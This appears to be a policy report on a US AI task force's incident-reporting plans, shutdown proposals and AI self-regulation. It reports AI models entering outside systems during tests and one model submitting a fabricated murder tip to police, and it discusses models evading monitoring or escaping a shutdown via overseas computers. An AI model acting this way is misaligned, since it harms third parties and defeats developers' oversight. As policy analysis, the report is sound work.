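They also said that notification was "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". The source of that obligation is unclear, because the leaders cited no statute. They referred to a memorandum of understanding with the frontier developers, presumably the accord, but the accord's four layers of controls do not include notifying the government. Curi and colleagues noted that the leaders did not explain in the statement how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties it would impose on a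 company that failed to notify it. The leaders do have informal leverage, because the government is a large customer and the FTC is already investigating two of the companies.

Anthropic had come forward voluntarily and was publicly scolded. The scolding was not unreasonable, since two weeks is a long time to wait before reporting a problem with a government website, but other companies will have noticed it. A company that finds a similar problem in its old test records, where outsiders are unlikely to look, now has a reason to keep quiet unless the task force makes silence riskier than reporting.

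### Emil Michael's notification system

Emil Michael is building the task force's early-warning system for breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. At the task force's meeting on November 12, he updated members on his progress on national standards, which would cover how AI developers report safety failures and share information about cyber threats, according to Constantin, who cited an administration statement to Reuters. The task force has not published a draft of the standards or a launch date.

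Michael has not announced a decision on any of the main design questions. The October statement and California's SB 53 differ widely on most of them.

| Question | October 9 statement | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What must a company report? | "Incidents involving their models" | Four narrow kinds of critical safety incident |
| How soon? | "Immediately" | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
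| Who must hear about it? | The entities involved and the public, with no government office named | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| What is the penalty for silence? | None stated | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| Is the report confidential? | No, the leaders expect "full transparency" | Yes, it is exempt from the state's public-records law |

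Reporting thresholds will be the hardest part to set. People try to jailbreak popular chatbots constantly, and a system that collected every success would make the serious ones hard to find. It would make more sense to ask for a jailbreak report only when the method works widely and gives access to something dangerous, such as help with a biological weapon. Cases where an AI model enters an outsider's system without permission are rarer, and should probably be reported every time, even if the model does no damage.

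Reporting deadlines can vary with the danger. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which several leading American developers have signed, gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 10 days for a death. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. A first notice could be very short if the company can correct it later.

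The Pentagon would be an odd place to send most reports, even though Michael works there. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, already takes reports of hacks and helps victims, and the Commerce Department's testing center has more expertise in how models behave, but neither has many staff to spare.

The biggest problem with the October statement is its approach to confidentiality. The leaders asked for full public transparency and for companies to "fully cooperate with federal and state law enforcement authorities". Incidents should eventually be made public, because the public has an interest in knowing which companies keep losing control of their models. But publishing too early can reveal a weakness to attackers before the victim has fixed it. And a company that expects its notice to reach Andrew Ferguson's investigators will have its lawyers edit every line, which delays the notice.

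American aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within 10 days, but the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Michael could copy this by sending AI reports to an office with no enforcement role and getting the FTC to promise leniency to those who report promptly. He would need the agreement of Ferguson, his fellow vice chair on the task force.

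Confidentiality also needn't mean total secrecy. Under the text of SB 53 posted by CounselStack, only Office of Emergency Services staff with a specific need to know may see developers' reports on the internal use of their models. The office must still give the legislature a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, with the first due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That is six weeks before the task force's own deadline. A very low count would suggest that California had set its threshold too high, since companies have disclosed so many incidents on their own.

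Under the state's law, the emergency office may also let developers follow federal reporting standards instead of California's, as long as the federal ones are at least as strict. Published guidance can qualify, so Michael could spare companies a duplicate report without an act of Congress. But guidance that made reporting voluntary would be unlikely to qualify.

### An incident from start to finish

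Suppose a new model gets into a hospital's scheduling system while its developer is testing it. No official procedure exists yet, but almost any procedure would require the people involved to take the same basic steps.

A developer can report an incident only if someone there notices it. Companies record what their models do in tests, but the records are too long for people to read in full, so automated monitors flag suspicious actions, and they miss some. Anthropic discovered its models' summer intrusions into real-world systems only by going back through more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). If the monitoring fails, a victim such as a hospital may notice before the developer does, and it would probably report an ordinary hack without knowing that AI was involved.

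The developer would then notify the government. The most useful facts to report are which systems the model reached, when it reached them, whether it is still running, and whom to call. The developer may not know the cause for weeks, but it shouldn't wait to find out, because the hospital could be making decisions with altered records in the meantime.

Officials would next have to decide how urgent the case is. It can wait a few days if the model looked at one page and stopped, but not if the model still has working passwords or may have left software behind. Officials should also check whether other developers have seen the same behavior. No single company can do this, which is the best reason for having a central system. The system only works if the staff who read the reports understand both hospital networks and AI agents.

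The developer would handle most of the immediate response by stopping the model, cutting off its internet access, canceling any passwords it had obtained and preserving the records. CISA could send staff to help the hospital if any were available, and the FBI would join in if a crime seemed possible. No civilian agency has a clear power to order the developer to shut the model down, so if the company wanted to keep testing, officials would have to persuade it to stop.

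The developer should warn the hospital as soon as it learns that the model entered the hospital's system. The hospital has to know what the model saw or changed so it can reset passwords and check its records. The task force expects companies to tell "the entities involved", but it has not said who checks that they did. Clayton's intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn anyone they learn is in danger of being killed, seriously injured or kidnapped. That duty was written with terrorists and assassins in mind and would not cover a hacked scheduling system.

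### The false tip in Philadelphia

A real case from 2026 went wrong mainly at the first step. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene. The sighting was made up, and the site had given no description.

Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The company later said it had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. So the model arguably broke none of its explicit instructions. If Michael defines an incident as a model disobeying its developer, he could miss cases like this one. A definition based on what happened to the outsider would include them.

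The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gave the dates when Anthropic found the tip and told the police.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| October 1 | A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have expired | 75 |
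| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |
| October 13 | California's 15 days would have expired | 87 |

Anthropic's own report dates the notice to October 8, a discrepancy that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) pointed out. The company said it told the police as soon as it finished its technical review. Either date would have met California's deadline and missed New York's by about a week, assuming the reporting period began on September 28.

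The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of that delay, 72 days, passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that period, however strict it was, and could even reward a company for not looking very hard. To shorten it, the government would have to require a minimum level of monitoring, such as a review, within a week, of every test that accessed the live internet. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring.

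Neither state's law would have required a report anyway. SB 53 covers these critical safety incidents:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

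The tip hurt nobody, and any deception was aimed at the police, not at Anthropic. The law also may not cover the model, because Haiku 4.5 was probably too small to pass the computing threshold for a frontier model. As of late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers under the law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Anthropic seems to regard itself as covered, since it has published a compliance framework for SB 53, but that would not make this incident reportable.

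New York's act was not yet in force. The version that passed in June 2025 included models acting on their own without a user's request, which sounds closer to the Philadelphia case, but it counted them only if the incident was demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Governor Hochul's later changes brought the law closer to California's. Neither a crime tip in a spam folder nor the visa applications would qualify under either version.

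The states wrote their laws to learn about catastrophes and near misses, so leaving out small embarrassments is defensible. But a model that invents a witness statement because nobody told it not to is an early sign of a problem that would be serious in a more capable model. The task force has already decided it wants these cases reported. Unless Michael's standards make this clear, companies that follow the state laws closely could still be in trouble with the White House.

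The case also shows that current reporting arrangements are scattered. Anthropic notified the police, the State Department and the task force separately, apparently on three successive days. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the company had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the government's AI testing center, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. Outsiders currently have little way of knowing which incidents a company has missed.

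### Getting critical sectors to report attacks

Developers will never see some attacks, so the task force also wants targets to report them. At the November 12 meeting, members discussed how banks, energy companies, emergency services and other critical infrastructure providers could report vulnerabilities and AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences.

That fear is reasonable, because a bank that admits a breach may face lawsuits from customers, questions from regulators and a falling share price. The task force can use only existing authorities, so it can ask federal agencies to be lenient with companies that report, but it can't stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing.

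A 2022 law directs CISA to write rules requiring critical infrastructure companies to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, and it bars lawsuits against companies merely for submitting these reports. Customers can still sue over the breach itself. If the task force wants to protect companies from those lawsuits too, it will need Congress to pass a new law, which would take away a remedy from people whose data a careless company had lost.

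The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called CISA 2015, though it is separate from the agency) protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other before or during an attack. It also exempts some defensive monitoring from wiretap rules. If an AI agent attacks one bank, the act lets that bank send the technical traces to its rivals within hours, without a long legal review.

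The act is due to expire on December 11, 2026, under a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*), and no renewal had been reported as of December 5. It first expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since extended it through short-term funding bills. It has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

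The act has supporters in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a long renewal. He wants an amendment to stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's top Democrat, said Paul "continues to be the impediment" (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). In early November, banks, utilities and other industries urged Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The industries also argued that AI had made renewal more pressing (Geller, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, 2026).

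A lapse would embarrass the task force, which would be asking companies to share more just as they lost their protection for sharing, but it might not be disastrous. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" during the year of temporary extensions. He thought the uncertainty might have deterred organizations that were considering whether to start sharing.

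Daniel wants Congress to renew the act as it stands for a few years and use the time to update it for AI. He thinks its definitions could already cover much of what companies need to share, but he would add distillation attacks. That seems sensible, because a developer that spots thousands of fake accounts copying its model should be able to warn its competitors without worrying about antitrust law. Renewal may become more likely in January, when Democrats take over the Senate and Paul loses the chairmanship. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan, the committee's next most senior Democrat, has cosponsored a 10-year extension.

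### A last-resort defense

All these measures assume that somebody can stop a dangerous model once they know about it. Rob Wasinger, a White House liaison at the State Department in Trump's first term, and Jianli Yang, a fellow at the Center for the National Interest, want the task force to plan for a case in which nobody can. In *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (The Hill, 2026), they proposed a system with an early-warning network, an emergency shutdown mechanism and a way to isolate dangerous AI abroad.

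The early-warning network would combine mandatory incident reports with independent monitoring, intelligence from infrastructure operators, and protection and rewards for whistleblowers. The network overlaps heavily with what Michael is building. The rewards are a good addition, since an engineer may know about a concealed incident long before any official does. Clayton used to run the SEC, which has paid whistleblowers large sums for years.

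The shutdown mechanism is much more ambitious. It would let the government halt dangerous computing at data centers when there was an independently verified, imminent threat to human existence and no safer alternative. Operators would have to be able to shut their systems down on a lawful order, because backup generators could keep data centers running after the power was cut. The chips would have features that could verify their location and disable them.

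To address threats from abroad, the United States would cut off dangerous foreign AI operations from American networks, agree on emergency procedures with allies, and set up a crisis channel with China.

Wasinger and Yang answer two objections. The first is that the system would weaken America against China. They reply that China regulates AI extensively and has still advanced quickly. The second is that a government could abuse such powers. They admit this, and would limit the powers with strict standards of evidence, a narrow scope, automatic expiry, and review by judges and Congress. The reply about China is weaker, because Chinese rules on what chatbots may say are little evidence of the effect of a switch that can turn off American data centers.

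A bigger problem is that they expect a real threat to unfold in hours, but the safeguards they want include independent verification that it is existential. Experts who have argued for years about whether AI could cause human extinction are unlikely to agree in an afternoon that a particular model is about to. A high standard of proof may delay the order until it is too late, but officials using a low one could respond to a false alarm by shutting down computing that hospitals and banks rely on.

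Chips that can be disabled remotely would also attract hackers. Nvidia, which signed the accord, argued in August 2025 that kill switches in its chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, because foreign customers would hesitate to buy such chips, but the security problem is real. An adversary that learned how to trigger the switch could turn off much of America's AI during a crisis. It might be safer to start with shutdown procedures that staff at each data center carry out by hand.

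A domestic shutdown also wouldn't stop a copy of the model already running overseas. The international part of the plan is supposed to deal with that, but blocking a capable AI system from the whole American internet would be extremely difficult, and the system could rent computers inside the country through an innocent-looking customer.

Wasinger and Yang accept that the task force can't build any of this in 120 days, and ask it instead to design the system, propose legislation and begin the technical work. Even that may be too much for a group that has not yet said how quickly a company must report a hack. The task force could start smaller, by running an exercise with the six signatories of the accord. Each company would have to show how long it takes to find and stop every running copy of one of its models, and whom it would call if it couldn't.

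## Avoiding overregulation and regulatory capture

The charter requires the task force to prevent both overregulation and regulatory capture. Governments overregulate when they write rules whose burdens outweigh their benefits. Companies capture a regulator when they get it to write or enforce rules in their favor. The two can overlap, because a large company may welcome an expensive rule that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But people who fear overregulation will want fewer rules, while those who fear capture may want stricter ones, written without the companies' involvement.

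### Compliance costs

Compliance hurts small firms most when its costs are fixed, so that every company pays about the same regardless of size. In 2021, researchers working for the European Commission estimated the cost of the EU's AI Act for companies selling high-risk software, such as programs for screening job applicants. A company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The setup alone would take about a fifth to a third of annual revenue for a start-up making €1 million a year, but less than 0.01% for a company making €10 billion.

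Europe's privacy law, which took effect in 2018, suggests that regulation can drive out products and concentrate a market. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that soon after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer outside suppliers of tools such as advertising and analytics, and the market for these tools had become 17% more concentrated.

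Other findings are less alarming. Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic estimated that American firms spent about 1.3% of their wage bill on compliance between 2002 and 2014. The share was highest at workplaces with around 500 employees rather than at the smallest ones, perhaps because lawmakers often exempt small firms. In France, where several labor rules begin at 50 employees, Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that the rules reduced innovation by about 5%, mostly by discouraging minor improvements rather than radical inventions.

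These rules all cover many firms, while a law on frontier models might cover fewer than a dozen. California's SB 53 already exempts smaller developers from its heaviest requirements. The studies are therefore a good reason to exempt small companies from AI rules, but a weak reason to exempt companies that can afford to train a frontier model.

Regulation can still burden small firms indirectly, because many of them build on models that others release for free. David Sacks, the task force's outside adviser, raised this in July when he objected to treating Chinese open-weight models as stolen goods. ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) relayed his examples, the start-ups Thinking Machines and Cursor, which had both further trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. A rule that made such models unusable would hurt these firms even if it exempted them from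 every reporting duty.

### How capture works

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. American aviation became a common example. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes, and it granted none of the 79 applications it received between 1950 and 1974 from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service.

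But aviation is also evidence that safety rules don't have to work this way. After Congress opened up the routes in 1978, many new airlines entered the market, although each still needed a safety certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driver's licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, similarly replied that licensing does not necessarily lead to capture and that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

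How strictly rules are enforced can depend on who enforces them. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many American banks, and Sumit Agarwal and three colleagues found that the federal ones downgraded banks about twice as often. State supervisors seemed to be more lenient out of concern for the local economy, and the researchers found no sign that they were hoping for jobs in banking. Federal officials could go easy on AI companies for a similar reason if they came to equate the companies' success with the country's.

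### The risk of not being first

Clayton argues against overregulation largely by warning about the risk of not being first. In cybersecurity, for example, the country whose models find a software flaw first can patch its own systems or break into someone else's. A rule that held back American models for six months would give Chinese developers that time to catch up.

The main reply came in September, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that speed creates its own dangers. He wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face hack also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar flaws could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars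 in damage. The hack is not in doubt, but his forecast is hard to check. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Opinion inside the companies has since moved further. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. Some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor by itself as soon as the summer of 2027, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

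Clayton and Amodei disagree less than these arguments suggest. Amodei also thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, opposes a general pause, and wants to keep the export controls on China. He believes American companies could slow down together without losing the country's lead.

That works only if the lead is longer than the delay. A country that is two months ahead would lose its lead by waiting three. As director of national intelligence, Clayton can get a better estimate of the lead than almost anyone. The 120-day report would be much more useful if it included one, even as a rough range. It should also account for the risk that a rival steals the model, which would leave little of the lead.

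### How FINRA polices brokers

If the administration wants safety rules without a new federal regulator, its most likely choice is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), an industry body that sets and enforces rules for its members. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The SEC supervises FINRA, so Clayton knows it well from his time as SEC chairman.

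FINRA's power comes from a 1938 act of Congress that let brokers' associations register with the SEC and regulate their own members. Today nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join FINRA. It has more than 3,000 member firms, whose fees pay for most of its work. Its board must have more governors from outside the industry than from inside it. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, with seats set aside for small firms, so the biggest brokers can't choose the board by themselves.

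To make a rule, FINRA files a draft with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. Most rules can take effect only after the SEC approves them. When a broker breaks one, FINRA's enforcement staff can bring a complaint before a hearing panel. A broker who loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. FINRA can fine firms, expel them, or bar people from the business. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million.

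This system has failed before. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market kept the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide, at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, was supposed to police them but missed or ignored the problem. Two professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, exposed the pattern in 1994 using trading data. In 1996 the SEC censured the association, which agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement. The problem was corrected because outsiders had data and a regulator had legal power.

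An AI body made up of the accord's signatories would start with very little of this.

| | FINRA | The accord's six companies |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal securities law | A voluntary pledge |
| Members | More than 3,000 firms | Six |
| Governing board | Outsiders outnumber the industry | None |
| New rules | The SEC approves most of them | The companies agree among themselves |
| Discipline | Fines, suspensions and expulsion | None |
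| Supervising agency | The SEC | None |

The size of an SRO's membership matters most when it has to punish a member. FINRA could expel its largest broker and keep operating. If an SRO with six members expelled OpenAI, it would lose its authority over one of the companies it most needed to oversee, and OpenAI could keep releasing models.

A small group can sometimes police itself well. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities that ran American nuclear plants set up an institute to inspect one another. They had a strong incentive to take the inspections seriously, since another accident would have hurt them all. But they also knew the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut a plant down.

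The lack of a statute causes two legal problems. The first is that antitrust law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce, and a promise to train models more slowly could look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Brokers have more protection because the SEC supervises their rules. The Supreme Court relied on that supervision in 1975 when it rejected an antitrust challenge to stockbrokers' fixed commissions. Andrew Ferguson's FTC is one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, so he could at least tell the companies what they may safely agree on.

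The other problem would arise if membership became compulsory. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably can't hold that much government power on its own. An AI body that could keep a company's models off the market would need a government agency to oversee it, which the White House hoped to avoid.

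### Designs for an AI standards body

People were discussing the FINRA model well before the task force existed. On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a FINRA-like standards body for frontier AI. Developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, and later required to release models in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

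That month, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy examined the idea in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They thought a FINRA-style body could be reasonable but identified five problems to solve first.

- Independence. Companies would pay for the body that judges them, much as bond issuers paid the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Outside board members can help, though their own loyalties may shift over time.
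- National security. The body would hold secrets about every leading model, which would make it a prime target for spies.
- Legitimacy. Allies may not accept an American body that the industry funds. The public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
- Access and talent. Evaluators currently see only what companies let them see, and most of the people who can test frontier models well work for the private sector.
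- Measurement. Nobody has a settled way to test these models, and a certificate can become outdated when a model changes.

The first proposed remedy was to divide the work and its funding. Only neutral funders outside the industry would pay for defining "safe". AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment, and evaluation would be a separate function. This is a good rule because it uses the companies' money where they have the least chance to influence the result. But it requires someone else to pay for the standards, and the task force has no budget.

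Nguyen returned to the subject on October 7 in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations about the new task force. He expected Clayton to give the six companies implicit approval to form an SRO, with the task force offering voluntary guidance and considering whether the government needed stronger powers over the SRO. He identified five potential problems: who sets the standards, whether the public and allies accept the SRO, how it responds to national security incidents, how it makes open-weight models safe, and how the country keeps competing with China.

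On standards, Nguyen expected the companies to focus on whether AI can develop itself, how dangerous its cyber, biological and chemical abilities are, and how controllable it is, measures he called narrow. Security officials would also want to know whether a model can produce classified insights, and civil society groups would want to know whether it leaks personal information. He proposed bringing in a national laboratory such as Sandia to represent the security agencies, and a technology policy group, chosen by civil society, to represent the public.

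To win trust, the SRO would add a second class of members, including government laboratories, public-interest groups, and banks and health care companies that use frontier AI. If the companies rejected their advice, these members could say so publicly or take the matter to an overseer chosen by the task force. They would have less power than the outsiders on FINRA's board, who hold a majority of the votes. Nguyen also wanted the task force and the SRO to agree on incident notification procedures, which overlaps with the system Emil Michael is building.

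Open-weight models would make any such arrangement less effective, since a developer in China can publish a powerful model without joining an American SRO. Strict rules for members could even push customers toward models from companies that follow none.

### The accord working group

The working group on the accord, which Clayton leads with Sean Cairncross, would be a natural place to settle some of these issues. But the White House does not appear to have announced who else belongs to it, how often it meets, or whether smaller developers and public-interest groups can take part.

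The two leaders could use the group just to ask the six companies about their progress on the accord's four layers of controls. Or they could ask to see draft standards, invite comments from outsiders and send weak drafts back, which would be an informal version of the SEC's job. The companies could legally refuse, because neither Clayton nor Cairncross has power to regulate them, but few would want to turn down the White House.

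Cairncross works mainly on cybersecurity, so the group may find it easier to judge standards on hacking than on biology or loss of control. His office refused to release documents on the testing framework, so he can't be relied on to publish the companies' draft standards.

### Amodei's plan and Sacks's charge

The most direct test of the capture clause so far began on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for binding rules on frontier developers, under five headings:

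- risk assessments, including for models that a company uses only internally
- testing and auditing by the government or licensed outsiders, with government power to block a release or a training run
- embedded evaluators, outside experts with the kind of access that employees have
- a speed limit on self-improvement, with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one
- pacing, under which an agency could stop models that reached certain capabilities without safeguards to match

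Parekh (2026) observed in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the powers over testing and pacing together come close to requiring a license to train AI models. Amodei would let states go further than federal law in most areas and would not shield companies from lawsuits.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". As VandeHei and Allen reported, he argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, especially when they sell a single family of models. He said the plan would not work at all for the businesses that are building large numbers of small custom models.

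His best arguments concern more than cost. A company with a frontier model would have lawyers and engineers who know how to get the agency's approval. A challenger would have to learn the process just as it was running short of money. Whoever set the capability thresholds would need advice from people who understand frontier models, and many of those people work for Anthropic and its largest rivals. A modest rule could also expand over the years to cover firms Congress never meant to include.

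Anthropic's own lobbying lends some support to Sacks's argument. In October somebody leaked its draft of a federal AI bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei's November essay is much more favorable to the states, but Anthropic may not fight very hard for that position, given what it proposed in October.

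Critics well to Sacks's left share some of his suspicion. Karpf (2026) pointed out in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. Both wanted someone other than the companies to be in charge, a conclusion far from Sacks's.

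The best argument for Amodei is that his plan would restrict Anthropic more than almost anyone. The waiting period would slow a leading company most and give its rivals time to catch up. Government agencies and evaluators could also inspect Anthropic and stop its work. Companies seeking regulatory capture don't usually ask for a regulator that can shut down their next product. And if the big labs wanted this plan as a barrier against newcomers, OpenAI should have welcomed it. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on AI's capabilities, but Parekh noted that they specified no role for government or means of enforcement. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

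Anthropic has already delayed initial training of its next model by six weeks and promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training. Those 14 days are far short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants in law. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the promise to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The promise is too small a sacrifice to prove much about Anthropic's motives either way.

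*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability to keep the companies in check. The European Union's strict liability rules for AI start on December 9, so the task force may soon be able to see how this approach works in practice. Liability avoids giving an agency the power to pick winners, and large companies can't easily use it against start-ups. But American product liability covers products on sale, so it would have done little for Hugging Face.

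On balance, the charge of regulatory capture is weak against the plan Amodei describes, but stronger against what a law based on it might become. Most of Sacks's objection would disappear if Congress exempted small custom models. Safety advocates would then object, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards. Congress could exempt small models unless they had dangerous capabilities, but someone would have to pay for the testing. If the government paid, start-ups would have little reason to object.

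### Self-regulation and the same charge

Sacks praised the accord in September, but by his own standard it deserves at least as much suspicion as Amodei's plan. Under the accord, six large companies have agreed to write safety standards together, and no start-up has a vote. Under Amodei's plan, Congress would write the rules and an agency would enforce them, so the companies would have to influence Congress or the agency to get their way.

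For now, the accord applies only to the companies that signed it, so Sacks could answer that it places no burden on start-ups. But voluntary standards often become compulsory. The Justice Department's guidance for prosecutors, which covers businesses that merely use AI, already cites the accord. Under Hassabis's proposal, a company would eventually have to pass the standards body's review before releasing a model in the United States.

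Companies can use a private rule-making body to block competitors, as makers of steel electrical conduit did in 1980. A private association was deciding whether its model electrical code, which many states and cities adopted as law, should allow plastic conduit. The steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastics manufacturer sued under antitrust law, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favor in 1988. A group of six AI companies wouldn't need to recruit outside voters, because the companies would already control the vote.

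The six may be more tempted to write weak standards than to keep rivals out. Nvidia sells chips for training AI models, so it would have a reason to oppose a limit on computing. Every member would have a reason to avoid tests that its own model might fail. Letting companies check their own products can be dangerous. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

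The task force's December 31 deadline for hiring external safety auditors has already created a small version of regulatory capture. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. The government could instead assign auditors from an approved list and have the companies pay for them through a common fund. Clayton and Cairncross could ask the six companies to agree to this without waiting for Congress.
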